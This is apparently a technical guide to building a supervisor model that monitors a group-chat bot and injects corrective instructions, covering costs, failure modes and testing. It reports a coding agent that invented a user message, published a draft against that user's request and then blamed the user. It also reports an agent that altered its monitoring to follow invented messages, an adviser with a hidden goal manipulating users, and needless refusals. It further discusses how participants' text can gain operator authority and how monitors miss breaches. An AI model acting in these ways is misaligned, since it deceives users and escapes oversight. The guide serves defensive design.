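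In customer service tasks, the fast model's replies also frequently contained made-up facts or misreported the slow model's output. The tests had one user at a time, with most interruptions switched off, so a voice meeting with Ana, Ben and the bot would be harder. The supervisor's instruction should therefore be short, and when a breach is serious, the application should stop the bot's speech instead of relying on the bot to correct itself mid-sentence.

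### A formula for the running cost

For a supervisor that uses a small model on every window and a large one on the doubtful cases, the daily cost is

cost = (M / k) × (s + f × g)

M is the number of messages a day, and k is the number of messages per evaluation. The small model costs s per call and the large one costs g, and f is the share of evaluations passed to the large model. The price of one call to either model is

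(r + w × t) × input price + v × output price

where r is the number of tokens in the rules and stored tables, w is the number of messages in the window, t is the number of tokens per message, and v is the number of tokens in the verdict, including any reasoning.

Take a company with 100,000 chat messages a day that evaluates every message and passes on 2%. The prices are from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the other numbers are assumptions:

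| | Small model (Claude Haiku 5.5) | Large model (Claude Opus 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and tables | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Window, at 50 tokens per message | 20 messages | 180 messages |
| Verdict | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $0.10 and $0.50 | $4 and $20 |
| Price of one call | $0.000225 | $0.05 |
| Calls per day | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per day | $22.50 | $100 |

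The total is $122.50 a day. The large model accounts for four-fifths of it although it reads only one window in 50, so the total depends mostly on f. At 0.2%, the share that DoorDash reports for its trained classifier, the large model would cost $10 a day. At the roughly 10% that DoorDash's first filter passed on, it would cost $500. Doubling the small model's window to 40 messages would add $10 a day, which would be recovered if the extra context settled a tenth of the doubtful cases.

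A supervisor that reads the full chat history can reuse the provider's cache of the earlier messages, whereas a moving window starts with a different message each time. On Haiku, reading 20,000 cached tokens costs $0.0002, the same as reading 2,000 new ones. In an active chat, the full history may therefore cost hardly more than a short window, unless the chat goes quiet for longer than the cache lasts or the request exceeds 100,000 tokens. Haiku charges five times as much per token above that length, even for cached text.

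Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second at double the price. If a long verdict takes 5 seconds to write, fast mode could cut that to 2 seconds, but it would raise the large model's bill from $100 to $200 a day. A half-price service for work that can wait is too slow for live evaluations but suits a nightly check of chats that the small model cleared.

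The formula leaves out discarded drafts and forced replies, which cost as much as any other reply from the bot. It also doesn't apply to companies that run their own models, because they pay for hardware whether or not anyone is chatting.

The supervisor costs very little for one team. At the rates above, it would cost about 25 cents a day if Ana and Ben's chat had 200 messages a day. Evaluating only every third message would save at most 16 cents a day, and in the worked example it would raise the share of breaches followed by an uninstructed reply from 10% to 35%.

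## How these systems fail and how to recognise it

Ana and Ben see only what the bot posts, so different failures can look the same to them. If the bot accepts Ben's rows, the supervisor may have missed his plan, blamed Ana for it, or not been running. Usually, the only way to tell which happened is to check the application's log.

Some of these failures have documented cases, mostly in voice agents, coding agents and consumer chatbots. Others are inferences from the design.

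### Blaming the wrong person

Models are much better at telling who said what when each line carries a speaker label. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on conversations with three simulated people. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 4.8% of the questions correctly from a written transcript without speaker labels, and 87.5% when each turn had an anonymous label. The gap is partly due to how the questions were selected, because the researchers kept only those that a model had failed without speaker information. Even so, the result suggests that LiveKit's observer may confuse speakers in a group chat, because its transcript labels every line "caller".

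A text chat platform records who sent each message, but voice software has to work out who is speaking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.3% when given the recordings, and the best agent built for live conversation scored 32.6%. Telling five of the live agents that several people might be speaking changed their scores by about three points at most. The voices were synthetic and distinct, and they never overlapped, so a real meeting would probably be harder. A supervisor for voice chat should therefore read a transcript with speaker labels instead of listening to the audio.

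Better models still confuse speakers. In *MSU-Bench* (2026), another test with several speakers, wrong-speaker answers made up 67% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors in the second tier of questions. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) found that open-source speech models made a disproportionate number of errors when the speaker changed.

The evidence from labelled text is less direct. Yang and colleagues gave models requests from several named users at once. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out compatible requests with 94.2% accuracy and conflicting ones with 86.8%. Some of that drop comes from choosing badly between requests rather than mixing up the users.

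If the supervisor blamed the wrong person in Ana and Ben's chat, users would see the bot ask Ana to stop offering rows. To prevent this, the supervisor should return the number of the message that contains the breach, and the application should use that number to look up the sender. The supervisor should also quote a few exact words from the message as evidence. If the message doesn't contain those words, the application should discard the verdict.

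### Mistaking a quotation for a statement

Suppose Ana writes, "Ben asked if he could paste the rows without card numbers, and I don't think he should." Her message contains Ben's whole plan, but she is objecting to it.

Automated moderation often misjudges messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, which checks live chat on Twitch. It blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or empower. On some datasets it passed up to 94% of hateful messages, but it removed all of them once the researchers added slurs, so it evidently relies heavily on slurs to detect hate.

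A classifier can also make the opposite error and let a real violation through. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple classifiers on 144 messages in a mix of Hindi and English, half using a slur as abuse and half condemning it. The researchers masked the slur so that only the surrounding words could distinguish the two. The best classifier flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 abusive messages. A current language model may do better, but it could make the same error if Ben wrote "I know we shouldn't share these" above three real rows.

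Repeating a customer record discloses it again, even though repeating someone's plan doesn't amount to making one. Many chat platforms copy the earlier message into a reply, so if Ana answers message 10 with "please delete this", her reply may contain the customers' details too. The application should mark quoted text with its original sender, and the rule's examples should include both cases. The bot can then ask for both copies to be deleted without accusing Ana of leaking the details.

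### Mistaking the instruction for a participant's words

The bot can also misjudge where a message came from. It might write "as Ben said, invented rows are safer" when only the supervisor had said so.

The clearest examples involve Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking the agent to list the worst typos in a draft article. It found five, then wrote itself a message saying they were intentional and it should publish. It published the draft and later insisted that the message had come from Dwyer. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Young reports that the agent invented human messages while monitoring training runs unattended, and sometimes changed its monitoring to follow them.

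People disagree about why models mix up who said what. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, suspected the software around the model, but others reported similar errors with other models and interfaces. The errors seemed more common as a conversation neared the context limit. None of these reports gives an error rate.

A group bot may also write a line for a participant such as Ben, because every participant's message in its context starts with a name and the bot may continue the pattern. This risk is an inference. The application should discard any draft that contains such a line, and it should accept permission only from a stored message that a participant sent. If the bot attributes a statement to Ben, a search of his messages will show whether he made it.

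### Stale and contradictory instructions

An instruction may reach the bot after Ana and Ben have moved on from discussing customer rows to talking about lunch. The bot then brings up the rows for no apparent reason. To find the cause, a builder can compare the last message the supervisor read with the message the bot was answering.

Fortune (2026) reported that hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude telling them to go to sleep, sometimes several times in one conversation and often at the wrong time of day. Some found it thoughtful and others annoying. The cause is unknown and may have nothing to do with injected text.

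In another case, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code and two related products to three product changes, and resolved the problems by 20 April 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer, singled out one of the changes on his blog. The software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

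A supervisor's application could keep including an instruction meant for one reply in later requests to the bot. The bot would then ask Ben for an invented row in every answer. Giving each instruction an ID and counting the requests that contain it would reveal the fault.

Instructions can also arrive in the wrong order. With Anthropic's models, a system message outranks any that appear earlier in the conversation. Suppose Ben agrees to invent a row while a slow model is still evaluating his original plan. A fast model detects his agreement, and the application tells the bot that the concern is closed. Then the slow model's verdict arrives, and the application sends an instruction based on older messages, which outranks the one that closed the concern.

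LiveKit's observer runs one evaluation at a time, so its verdicts arrive in order, but verdicts from a cascade of two models may not. The application can record the last message each verdict covers and drop any verdict older than one it has already applied to the same concern.

### How a second breach passes unnoticed

LiveKit's observer injects an instruction for each type of breach only once per session. If Ana and Ben's company used that code with its customer-data rule, a morning might go like this:

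1. At 10:02, Ben offers to paste real rows. The observer injects an instruction and adds the rule to its list of types already handled.
2. At 10:05, Ben agrees to invent a row. The rule stays on the list.
3. At 11:20, Ana pastes a real row. The evaluating model returns "true", but the code finds the rule on the list and does nothing.

The code also skips the log entry for the violation. Someone who reads the log later will find only one breach and one instruction, and may conclude that the system worked. The old instruction, a request for Ben to invent a row, is still in the bot's context, but it is little help with a row that Ana has already posted.

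Without the limit, the observer could inject the same instruction after every message while Ben's offer stayed in the window. Tracking the rule, participant and severity together would catch Ana's row but miss a second paste by Ben at the same severity. Recording which message each verdict cites is better, because the application can then act only when the cited message is new, while still logging every verdict.

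### Leaked instructions and a suspicious bot

An injected instruction can reach the group even if the bot never quotes it. The evidence here comes from users' accounts rather than measurements. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem*, a critical opinion piece, describes a reminder Claude received in long conversations, which users could read in the display of the model's reasoning. It reportedly told Claude to stop praising users' ideas, look for flaws and watch for mental health symptoms. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI companion, claims the reminder was silently attached to the user's message once the conversation reached a certain length or a classifier raised an alarm.

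If the bot revealed its reasoning or instructions in Ana and Ben's chat, Ana could read the supervisor's assessment of Ben. The application should keep the bot's reasoning out of the chat and compare each draft reply with the current instructions. If the draft and the instructions share a long run of words, the application can have the bot rewrite the reply.

Because some instructions will leak, they should contain only what participants could read without offence. LiveKit's instruction for suspected fraud breaks this rule. After the direction not to accuse the caller, it includes the sentence "The account has been flagged internally for review." The agent doesn't need that information to continue the call.

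People can resent the secrecy of an instruction more than the instruction itself. Willison (2026) describes the outcry over a policy in the system card for Claude Fable and Mythos that let the models limit their help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and said it would make the safeguard visible. The notice at the top of Ana and Ben's chat should prevent a similar surprise.

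An instruction can also affect replies that have nothing to do with it. Shih and colleagues added a notice about multiple speakers to the prompts of several voice agents. In a turn-based game, the share of appropriate behaviour fell from 31.3% to 12.5% for Ultravox and from 39.0% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Live. In a discussion, however, Gemini 2.5 Live's share rose from 36.7% to 85.2%. The notice was in the opening prompt and criticised no one, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about injected warnings, but it does show that a small addition can have large and unpredictable effects.

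In Ana and Ben's chat, the sign would be that the bot hedges or refuses when someone asks about date formats. The builder can send the same question privately with and without the instruction and compare the answers. If the instruction is the cause, the builder should rewrite it to describe one action and when to stop, rather than warn the bot about Ben in general.

### When participants' words gain the operator's authority

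The application has to treat everything participants write as untrusted, so their words can't change its rules. This applies to Ana and Ben, however honest they are, because either may paste an email from a stranger.

LiveKit's observer doesn't fully separate participants' words from the operator's. Its evaluating model reads the caller's words and returns a free-text field called "details", which the code adds to the system message. The field may repeat a false claim by the caller, which then carries the operator's authority. The code also puts the caller's words in the same message as the evaluating model's instructions. LiveKit doesn't report any such attack. The risk is an inference from its code and from Anthropic's warning against placing untrusted text in system messages.

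For most models that accept mid-conversation system messages, Anthropic allows an application to use one to relay what the user typed while the model was working. This is reasonable with one user, but in a group chat, relaying Ben's message this way would give it more authority than Ana's. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic instead recommends leaving the user's words in the user's turn and putting the application's notices in a separate system message. A group chat application should do this with every model.

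Fixed templates keep most of the participants' text out of the instruction, but a template that inserts Ben's display name still includes text he chose, so the application should take his name from the staff directory. It should also send the supervisor the rules and the chat separately and mark the chat as material to judge, not as instructions, although this helps only if the model processes the chat as marked.

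A narrow output format is a stronger defence because ordinary code can enforce it. The verdict might contain only a rule number, a message number and a severity from a fixed list, plus a short quotation that the application uses for checking and never passes to the bot. The application rejects anything else.

The supervisor should also have few powers. It needs no tools and no access to other chats, and none of its templates should grant permission for anything. Then, if a message misleads it, the worst result is a missed breach or an unnecessary intervention.

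If Ben claims that the data team has approved his plan, neither model should decide whether this is true. Yang and colleagues found leaks in their tests and concluded that systems need authorisation checks outside the model as well as rules in a prompt. Here, the application could look for the approval in a list that participants can't edit.

### Verdicts that are missing or unreadable

If LiveKit's observer can't read a verdict, it logs a warning without retrying, and the conversation continues as it would after a verdict of "no breach". The next message starts a new evaluation, which usually includes the earlier message in its window. But if nobody else writes, the supervisor may never evaluate Ben's last message.

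Small formatting errors in the model's output can also cause failures. The code treats a missing field as false. If the model returns "false" in quotation marks, however, the code treats it as true, because Python counts any non-empty text as true. The observer would then inject an instruction even though the model had found no breach.

The application should accept only the exact types it expects. If a verdict doesn't match, the application should retry once and, if the retry also fails, record the verdict as "unknown". A rising count of unknown verdicts could mean that a model update has changed the format.

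A call that never finishes is worse. LiveKit's published code sets no time limit, so it depends on the underlying library to end the call. If the library didn't, the code would treat the evaluation as still running and never start another. Ana and Ben would notice nothing. The application needs its own limit, perhaps ten seconds, and an alarm when the newest message is far ahead of the last one evaluated.

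### A gateway that moves the instruction

Many companies send requests to models through a gateway, which translates between the application and different providers. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM's gateway that affected Claude Code sessions running through Amazon Bedrock between 4 and 10 July 2026.

Claude Code started sending system messages partway through conversations, and older models rejected them. A customer worked around the errors by moving these messages into the opening system prompt, and LiteLLM adopted the change for every model on that route. But Claude Code added a new system message about every three turns, and each one now changed the start of the context and invalidated the prompt cache.

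For the customers who reported the fault, the cache hit rate fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Every request still returned a correct reply. LiteLLM's engineers had tested the change with single requests, which couldn't reveal a problem with a growing conversation. The fix limited the move to models that need it. One of Bedrock's two interfaces requires the move for all models, so sessions that use it still lose cached text.

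A supervisor that injects instructions would be vulnerable to the same fault. Moving an instruction could also change its effect, because Anthropic gives a mid-conversation message precedence over the opening prompt. That effect is only an inference, since LiteLLM reported no wrong replies. The application should log the number of cached tokens reported with each reply, which would show any loss of caching. Wang and colleagues also report new tests that run several turns against the real services and fail if a system message breaks the cache.

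### Carrying on or stopping when the supervisor is down

If the supervisor goes down in the parallel layout, the bot keeps talking unsupervised unless the builder has planned for the outage. With a gate, the bot stops replying unless the application lets replies through unchecked. The builder should choose either behaviour deliberately, because the default follows from the layout and may not suit the company.

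In the busy chat from the delay calculations, the bot posts 180 replies an hour and there is one breach. Stopping the bot for an hour would withhold 180 replies to prevent perhaps a single breach. That makes little sense for a bot that answers handbook questions, but it might for one that can email customer files.

A reduced service is probably best for Ana and Ben. The application can disable the bot's file and email tools while the bot keeps answering questions from the handbook. The customer-data rule should already be in the bot's own prompt, where it works without the supervisor. A simple filter for email addresses can also keep running. If the outage lasts more than a few minutes, the application should alert the person who reviews unclear cases.

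When the supervisor returns, it should read the messages it missed. The application needs to act on any customer data still visible in the chat, but if the participants have since dropped a plan, it should just log the plan.

### When both models miss the same thing

Both models in LiveKit's example come from the GPT-4.1 family, so they probably share much of their training. If the bot treats rows without card numbers as harmless, the supervisor may therefore do the same.

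Suppose the bot accepts 10% of offers like Ben's despite the rule in its prompt, and the supervisor misses 10% of such offers. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of the offers get past both, but if they make the same errors, 10% do and the supervisor adds no protection. A builder can measure the overlap by checking how many of the bot's errors the supervisor misses.

A supervisor from another provider may help catch the bot's mistakes, although models from different families also tended to agree in Tsirmpas and colleagues' comparison. Checks that don't use a language model, such as a search of the customer database, are less likely to share the models' mistakes. Using two providers also means that an outage can stop the supervisor while the bot continues unsupervised, whereas an outage at a shared provider stops both.

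### Supervisors that react to their own effects

A supervisor that reads the bot's replies can set off its own alarm. Suppose it adds up weak signs of danger with the cumulative sum, and its classifier wrongly counts every mention of real rows as a sign. The bot warns Ben not to paste real rows, Ben answers that he won't, and Ana thanks him for not sharing them. Together, the three messages set off the alarm, and the bot warns Ben again although he has just agreed.

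The bot's replies can still affect a supervisor that ignores them, because participants react to them. Ben may complain that the bot keeps refusing his customer rows, and the supervisor may take the complaint as renewed interest in posting them. This failure is inferred from the design.

A loop is easy to recognise in the log because the new verdicts cite the bot's warnings or replies to them. The application should label every reply that the bot wrote under an injected instruction. The supervisor can still check those replies against the bot's own rules, but it should not count them, or a participant's mere reaction to them, as evidence of a new plan. A new warning should require a new offer or real data in the chat.

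### Signs, checks and remedies

| Failure and cause | Visible sign | Check | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person blamed, because of missing or misread labels | The bot corrects Ana for Ben's offer | Compare the person named with the message's sender | Look up the sender by message number | Documented in tests of voice agents |
| Quotation taken for a statement | An alarm when someone objects to a plan | Read the cited words in context | Mark quotations and add examples to the rule | Documented in moderation of abuse |
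| Instruction taken for a participant's words | The bot cites something Ben never said | Search his stored messages | Use the system role and discard invented lines | Similar errors documented in coding agents |
| Stale or conflicting instruction, because verdicts arrive late | The bot returns to a closed subject | Compare the message numbers behind the verdict and the reply | Drop older verdicts | Inferred; a similar repetition bug is documented |
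| Second breach ignored, because of a limit per session | No response to new customer data | Compare all verdicts with the instructions sent | Record the message each verdict cites | Follows from LiveKit's code |
| Instruction leaked through a reply or displayed reasoning | Participants read the supervisor's notes | Compare drafts with current instructions | Hide the reasoning and leave out accusations | Users' accounts |
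| Instruction too strong or too broad | The bot hedges on unrelated questions | Ask the same question without the instruction | Request one action and state when it ends | Users' accounts and a related experiment |
| Participants' text copied into a system message | The bot treats Ben's claim as company policy | Search the instructions for text from the chat | Fixed formats, templates and few powers | Inferred from code and Anthropic's warning |
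| Unreadable verdict | Often none, or a needless warning | Count verdicts that fail the format check | Strict types and one retry | Follows from LiveKit's code |
| Instruction moved by a gateway | Higher costs | Log cached tokens for each reply | Test conversations of several turns | Documented at LiteLLM |
| Supervisor down | Often none | Compare the newest message with the last one evaluated | A time limit and a reduced service | Inferred |
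| Shared blind spot | The bot accepts a bad offer and no alarm follows | Measure how often both models miss the same case | Another model family and checks without a model | Inferred |
| Feedback loop | Repeated warnings after Ben has agreed | See whether verdicts cite the bot's own warnings | Require new evidence from a participant | Inferred |

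## Testing the system before and after launch

Different failures need different repairs, so a useful test measures each link in the chain from detection to result separately:

| Link | Measure | Cases to count |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of breaches and plans that the supervisor recognises | All breaches and plans in the test |
| Timing | Share of instructions that reach the bot before the reply that matters, and the delay in seconds and messages | Detected cases |
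| Obedience | Share of replies that do what the instruction asks | Cases where the instruction came in time |
| Needless interventions | Number per 1,000 messages | All messages |
| Result | Customer records posted, and participants' ratings of the chat | All chats, with and without the supervisor |

In Ana and Ben's chat, timing starts at message 6, where a careful reader would first suspect a plan, and the important reply is message 9.

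Counting needless interventions per 1,000 messages shows how often people would notice them. Shen and Shen estimate that an active group chat produces about 1,500 messages a day, so a rate of two per 1,000 would mean three needless interventions a day.

### How the losses multiply

Suppose a test contains 1,000 conversations that are heading for a breach. The supervisor detects 90% of them, which leaves 900. In 80% of those, the instruction arrives in time, which leaves 720. The bot obeys in 90% of those, which leaves 648:

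0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

The system works in about 65% of cases, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. The least reliable step deserves attention first, because raising detection to 95% would bring the overall success rate to only 68%, while delivering 95% of instructions on time would bring it to 77%.

Multiplying the three rates is valid only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous link. If a builder measures all three on the full set of cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on whether the same cases fail at several links.

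Detecting a harmful reply is only the first step in preventing harm, and a test of detection doesn't show whether the later steps work. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) tested SHIELD, a supervisor that looks for unhealthy emotional patterns in companion bots' replies. They report that it reduced the number of concerning conversations from 64 to 26 out of 498. But the 26 are what remains after subtracting the 38 that SHIELD detected, so the reduction treats every detected case as solved. Each test conversation was a single exchange, so a warning couldn't change anything afterwards. The test therefore measured only detection, with a rate of 59% and 22 false alarms.

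### Replaying recorded chats

The easiest test is to run the supervisor on old chats, provided the company may lawfully use them for this. The application has to reveal each chat one message at a time, because models do much better when they can read the whole chat first, as the timing test by Wang and colleagues showed. A supervisor that has already read message 10 will easily find Ben's plan in message 6.

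Labels based on what happened next can be wrong. Suppose that in an old chat Ben offers real rows and a colleague talks him out of it. The log contains no breach, so a simple script would count an alarm about his offer as false. Tsirmpas and colleagues point out the same weakness in research that judges whether a discussion needed a facilitator by whether it later escalated. That definition misses the cases where someone stepped in successfully. People should therefore label what a participant planned to do as well as what happened.

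Replay can't show how participants would have answered a different reply. In the recorded chat, the bot accepts Ben's offer in message 9 and he pastes the rows in message 10. If the supervised bot asks for an invented row instead, Ben still pastes the real rows in the recording, because he was answering the old message 9. The builder can judge the new reply, but the messages after it don't show its effect. Replay is therefore good for measuring detection, speed and needless alarms, and it can test obedience one reply at a time, but it can't show whether the supervisor prevents leaks.

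### Planting breaches in realistic transcripts

Most companies have few recorded leaks, so the builder has to write some. A good method is to take ordinary chats about a migration and add a plan to post records, using invented customers. The test chats should include a plan that one person drops, a record that two people post in parts, and someone quoting a plan to object to it. Each planted breach also needs a harmless version of the same length, such as one in which Ben offers invented rows from the start. Otherwise, the supervisor could score well by reacting to any mention of rows.

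The harmful plans in the test conversations should build up over several messages. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) tested models on harmful tasks given either in one request or step by step. Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful answers in 9.85% of the single requests and 86.36% of the conversations. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 0% to 14.39%, so a test made only of single messages would have missed its harmful answers.

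The people who write the planted cases should not have seen the supervisor's prompt, because they might copy its examples. The builder should also set some cases aside until the prompt is final. If the builder uses the same cases to adjust the prompt and to test it, a good score may only mean that the prompt fits those cases.

### Simulated participants

Unlike a recording, a model that plays Ben can react to the supervised bot. Burdisso and colleagues show how to set this up with their toolkit. They had GPT-4.1 play customers who varied in politeness and generated 200 conversations for each version of a support bot. For Ana and Ben's chat, the builder could vary how rushed Ben is, how firmly he holds to his plan and whether Ana objects.

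Simulated people may be easier or harder to influence than real ones. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a related supervisor with both. The supervisor reads a conversation between a person and an AI adviser and privately warns the person, not the adviser, about manipulation. With real people, an adviser with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without the supervisor and 30.4% with it. In simulation, the figures were 34.7% and 12.3%. The supervisor reduced the adviser's success in both cases, but the simulations suggested a much smaller danger. The comparison is rough because the simulations used more scenarios and other models.

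A builder can use simulation to find faults and compare versions of an instruction, but it is a poor way to estimate how many leaks will occur after launch.

### Running silently beside the live chat

The next step is to run the supervisor on live chats without letting it change anything. The application records each verdict and the instruction it would have sent. This gives the first realistic count of needless interventions and measures the delay and cost under normal traffic. The application can also have the bot write a second, hidden reply with the instruction in its context, to test whether the bot follows the instruction on real questions.

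Participants need the monitoring notice before the trial begins. If the supervisor finds real customer records during the trial, the application should alert the responsible person, because the company can't reasonably ignore a leak to protect the test results.

Missed breaches are hard to count in live chats. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen windows in which the supervisor found nothing, and they find no breach either. As explained below, up to 1% of such windows could still contain one. For the company with 10,000 windows a day, that could mean about 100 windows with missed breaches every day. People can check more efficiently by reviewing windows flagged by a different tool, such as a search for customer numbers, along with a small random sample.

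### Comparing randomly assigned chats

Only a comparison of live chats can show whether the supervisor improves the result. The company randomly assigns a supervisor to some chats and leaves the rest with the ordinary bot. It should randomize by chat rather than by person, because everyone in a chat reads the same replies. If the same people work together in several chats, randomizing by team is better, since a warning in one chat may change what they do in another.

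The company should count leaks in both groups with the same independent check. If it uses the supervisor's own verdicts, it will not count the leaks the supervisor misses, and the system will appear safer than it is.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* offers a useful set of questions for participants. After each discussion, participants rated how safe they felt, whether others heard them, how comfortable they were speaking, how much friction there was and how productive the group was. The researchers recorded the task outcome separately. In a test across 462 live three-person conversations, their new facilitator improved speaking comfort and reduced friction, with 24.7% fewer turns than the earlier versions. However, the researchers compared the new groups with groups from an earlier round, so differences between the participants could explain part of the result.

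Someone should also read the conversations, because the metrics alone can make a supervisor seem more harmful than it is. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, the supervisor reduced the success of honest advisers by 8.6 percentage points. But when an honest coding assistant asked for access to a folder, warned users typically offered it particular files or pasted the relevant text, so the work could continue.

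After launch, the builder should keep the planted cases as a fixed test, run them again whenever the rules, the prompts or either model changes, and add a new case for every failure found in live use. A monthly run is also sensible, because a provider can update a model without the company changing anything.

### How many trials are enough

A test without failures doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

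(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Strands Agents' 600 runs without a failure still leave a failure rate of 0.5% possible. At that rate, a company whose supervisors inject 10,000 instructions a day could have 50 failures a day.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one planted chat 600 times mostly tests that chat. The same problem affects live studies. In *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a model watched 24 groups of students discuss how to share the rent of a flat and decided turn by turn whether to have one of two robots step in. The study recorded 610 decisions, or about 25 per group. Decisions within a group resemble each other because the same people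 are talking. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 610 decisions carry about as much information as 180 independent ones:

610 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 180

Comparing two versions of the system takes many cases. Suppose the ordinary bot accepts 10% of offers like Ben's and the supervised bot accepts 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 430 offers per version. If one live chat in 50 contains such an offer, the test needs about 21,500 live chats per version. A small company can therefore use live chats to measure annoyance and delay, but will have to rely mainly on planted and simulated cases to compare the rates of rare leaks.

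### EmoGuard, the closest published test

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the whole process, from a supervisor's advice to its effect on the person in the chat. The supervisor, EmoGuard, advised bots that play fictional characters on the chat platform Character.AI. After every three turns, three modules assessed the user's emotions and thinking and the direction of the conversation. A fourth combined their findings into advice for the character.

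GPT-4o played users with depression. The simulated user filled in a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, before and after each ten-round conversation. A rise of five points or more counted as clinically significant worsening. The share of conversations with such worsening fell with EmoGuard on, from 9.4% to 0% when the character was a domineering chief executive and from 4.2% to 0% when it was a demon.

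These percentages come from very few conversations. The general test design has eight conversations with each of three simulated patients, or 24 per character, so a single conversation accounts for 4.2%. Even if no patient worsens in 24 conversations, the true rate of worsening could still be about 12%, which is higher than both starting rates.

The starting rates are also uncertain. Qiu and colleagues chose these two characters because an earlier round had found worsening in 29.2% and 8.3% of conversations (seven and two out of 24). They don't explain why the rates without EmoGuard were so much lower in the second test. One likely reason is that they picked characters with high rates, and an unusually high rate tends to fall when the measurement is repeated. The 9.4% figure doesn't match any whole number of conversations out of 24, though it would fit three out of 32.

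The conclusion depends on the baseline, because a fall from seven in 24 to none would be unlikely to happen by chance, but a fall from one in 24 to none could easily happen by chance. In a further experiment with characters played by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, EmoGuard at first reduced worsening only moderately. The rate of worsening fell by more than half after the researchers revised EmoGuard using the conversations that went badly.

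No real person took part in the test. The simulated patient read the chat history and then rated its own depression, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not react as a real patient would. Each conversation had one user, so the test did not show whether a bot in a group would correct the right person.

### Later tests

Guo and colleagues' study provides stronger evidence that injected instructions change what a bot writes. Their supervisor, TrajSafe, reads each user message before the bot answers and either adds nothing or adds an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose or steer towards a safer task. In the study, simulated users pursued 132 harmful goals and 146 harmless ones over several turns.

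| Bot | Harmful conversations, without and with TrajSafe | Needless refusals, without and with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.36%, 9.85% | 8.90%, 11.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.42%, 0.76% | 21.23%, 21.92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.39%, 0.76% | 12.33%, 15.07% |

For GPT-5-mini, the number of harmful conversations fell from 19 to one, which is too large a drop to be chance. TrajSafe also increased the average time per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds with the Llama bot.

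The result depended heavily on training. A supervisor with only a prompt intervened on 94 to 96% of turns in harmless conversations, while TrajSafe intervened on 5 to 6%. A builder who only writes a prompt for Ana and Ben's supervisor shouldn't expect TrajSafe's results. The simulated users were also deliberately malicious, and each spoke to the bot alone.

Neither of the 2026 studies with several real speakers tested whether an instruction from a second model stops someone from breaking a rule. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* studied a single model that speaks without instructions from another, and the robots in the other study were meant to help students agree on the rent.

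### When human labellers disagree

Two people should label each case separately before discussing it. Ben-Zion and colleagues had a single psychotherapist label every conversation, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on that person's judgement.

Simple percent agreement misleads when breaches are rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 windows, each finds 40 breaches, and they agree on 20 of them. They agree on 96% of all windows, but on only half of the breaches each one found. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.48 in this example, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

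Some disagreement remains even after careful thought, as it did among the experts in Wang and colleagues' study of when a facilitator should step in. They kept their original choice of ideal moment in 85% of the cases they reconsidered after seeing the others' choices. One person's chosen moment matched another's ideal only 40.6% of the time, but fell within the range the other would accept 76.1% of the time. A test of timing should therefore accept an intervention at any message within a range. For the customer-data rule, labellers should keep an "unclear" category and report results with and without those cases. If they often disagree about the same kind of message, the rule probably needs another example.

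### Checking a model judge

A model can grade thousands of replies, but the builder has to check its grades against people's on the company's own cases. The builder should also hide which version wrote each reply from the model. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* used a judge model that agreed with human labellers at a kappa of 0.70, and it rated the new facilitator's decisions as better 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. But the same judge was also used to develop the facilitator, which may partly have learned to score well with that particular judge. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by training TrajSafe with one harm classifier and testing it with another.

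Ordinary code is better than a model judge where it can answer the question. In Burdisso and colleagues' test, a model judge found that the largest support bot always asked customers to verify their accounts when it should, but a program that checked the bot's actions found that the bot used its tools in the right order in only 56% of those conversations. In Ana and Ben's chat, a model judge can assess whether message 9 is polite, but searching for the invented customers' details is a more reliable way to tell whether anyone posted a record.

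### The same bot with the rules in its own prompt

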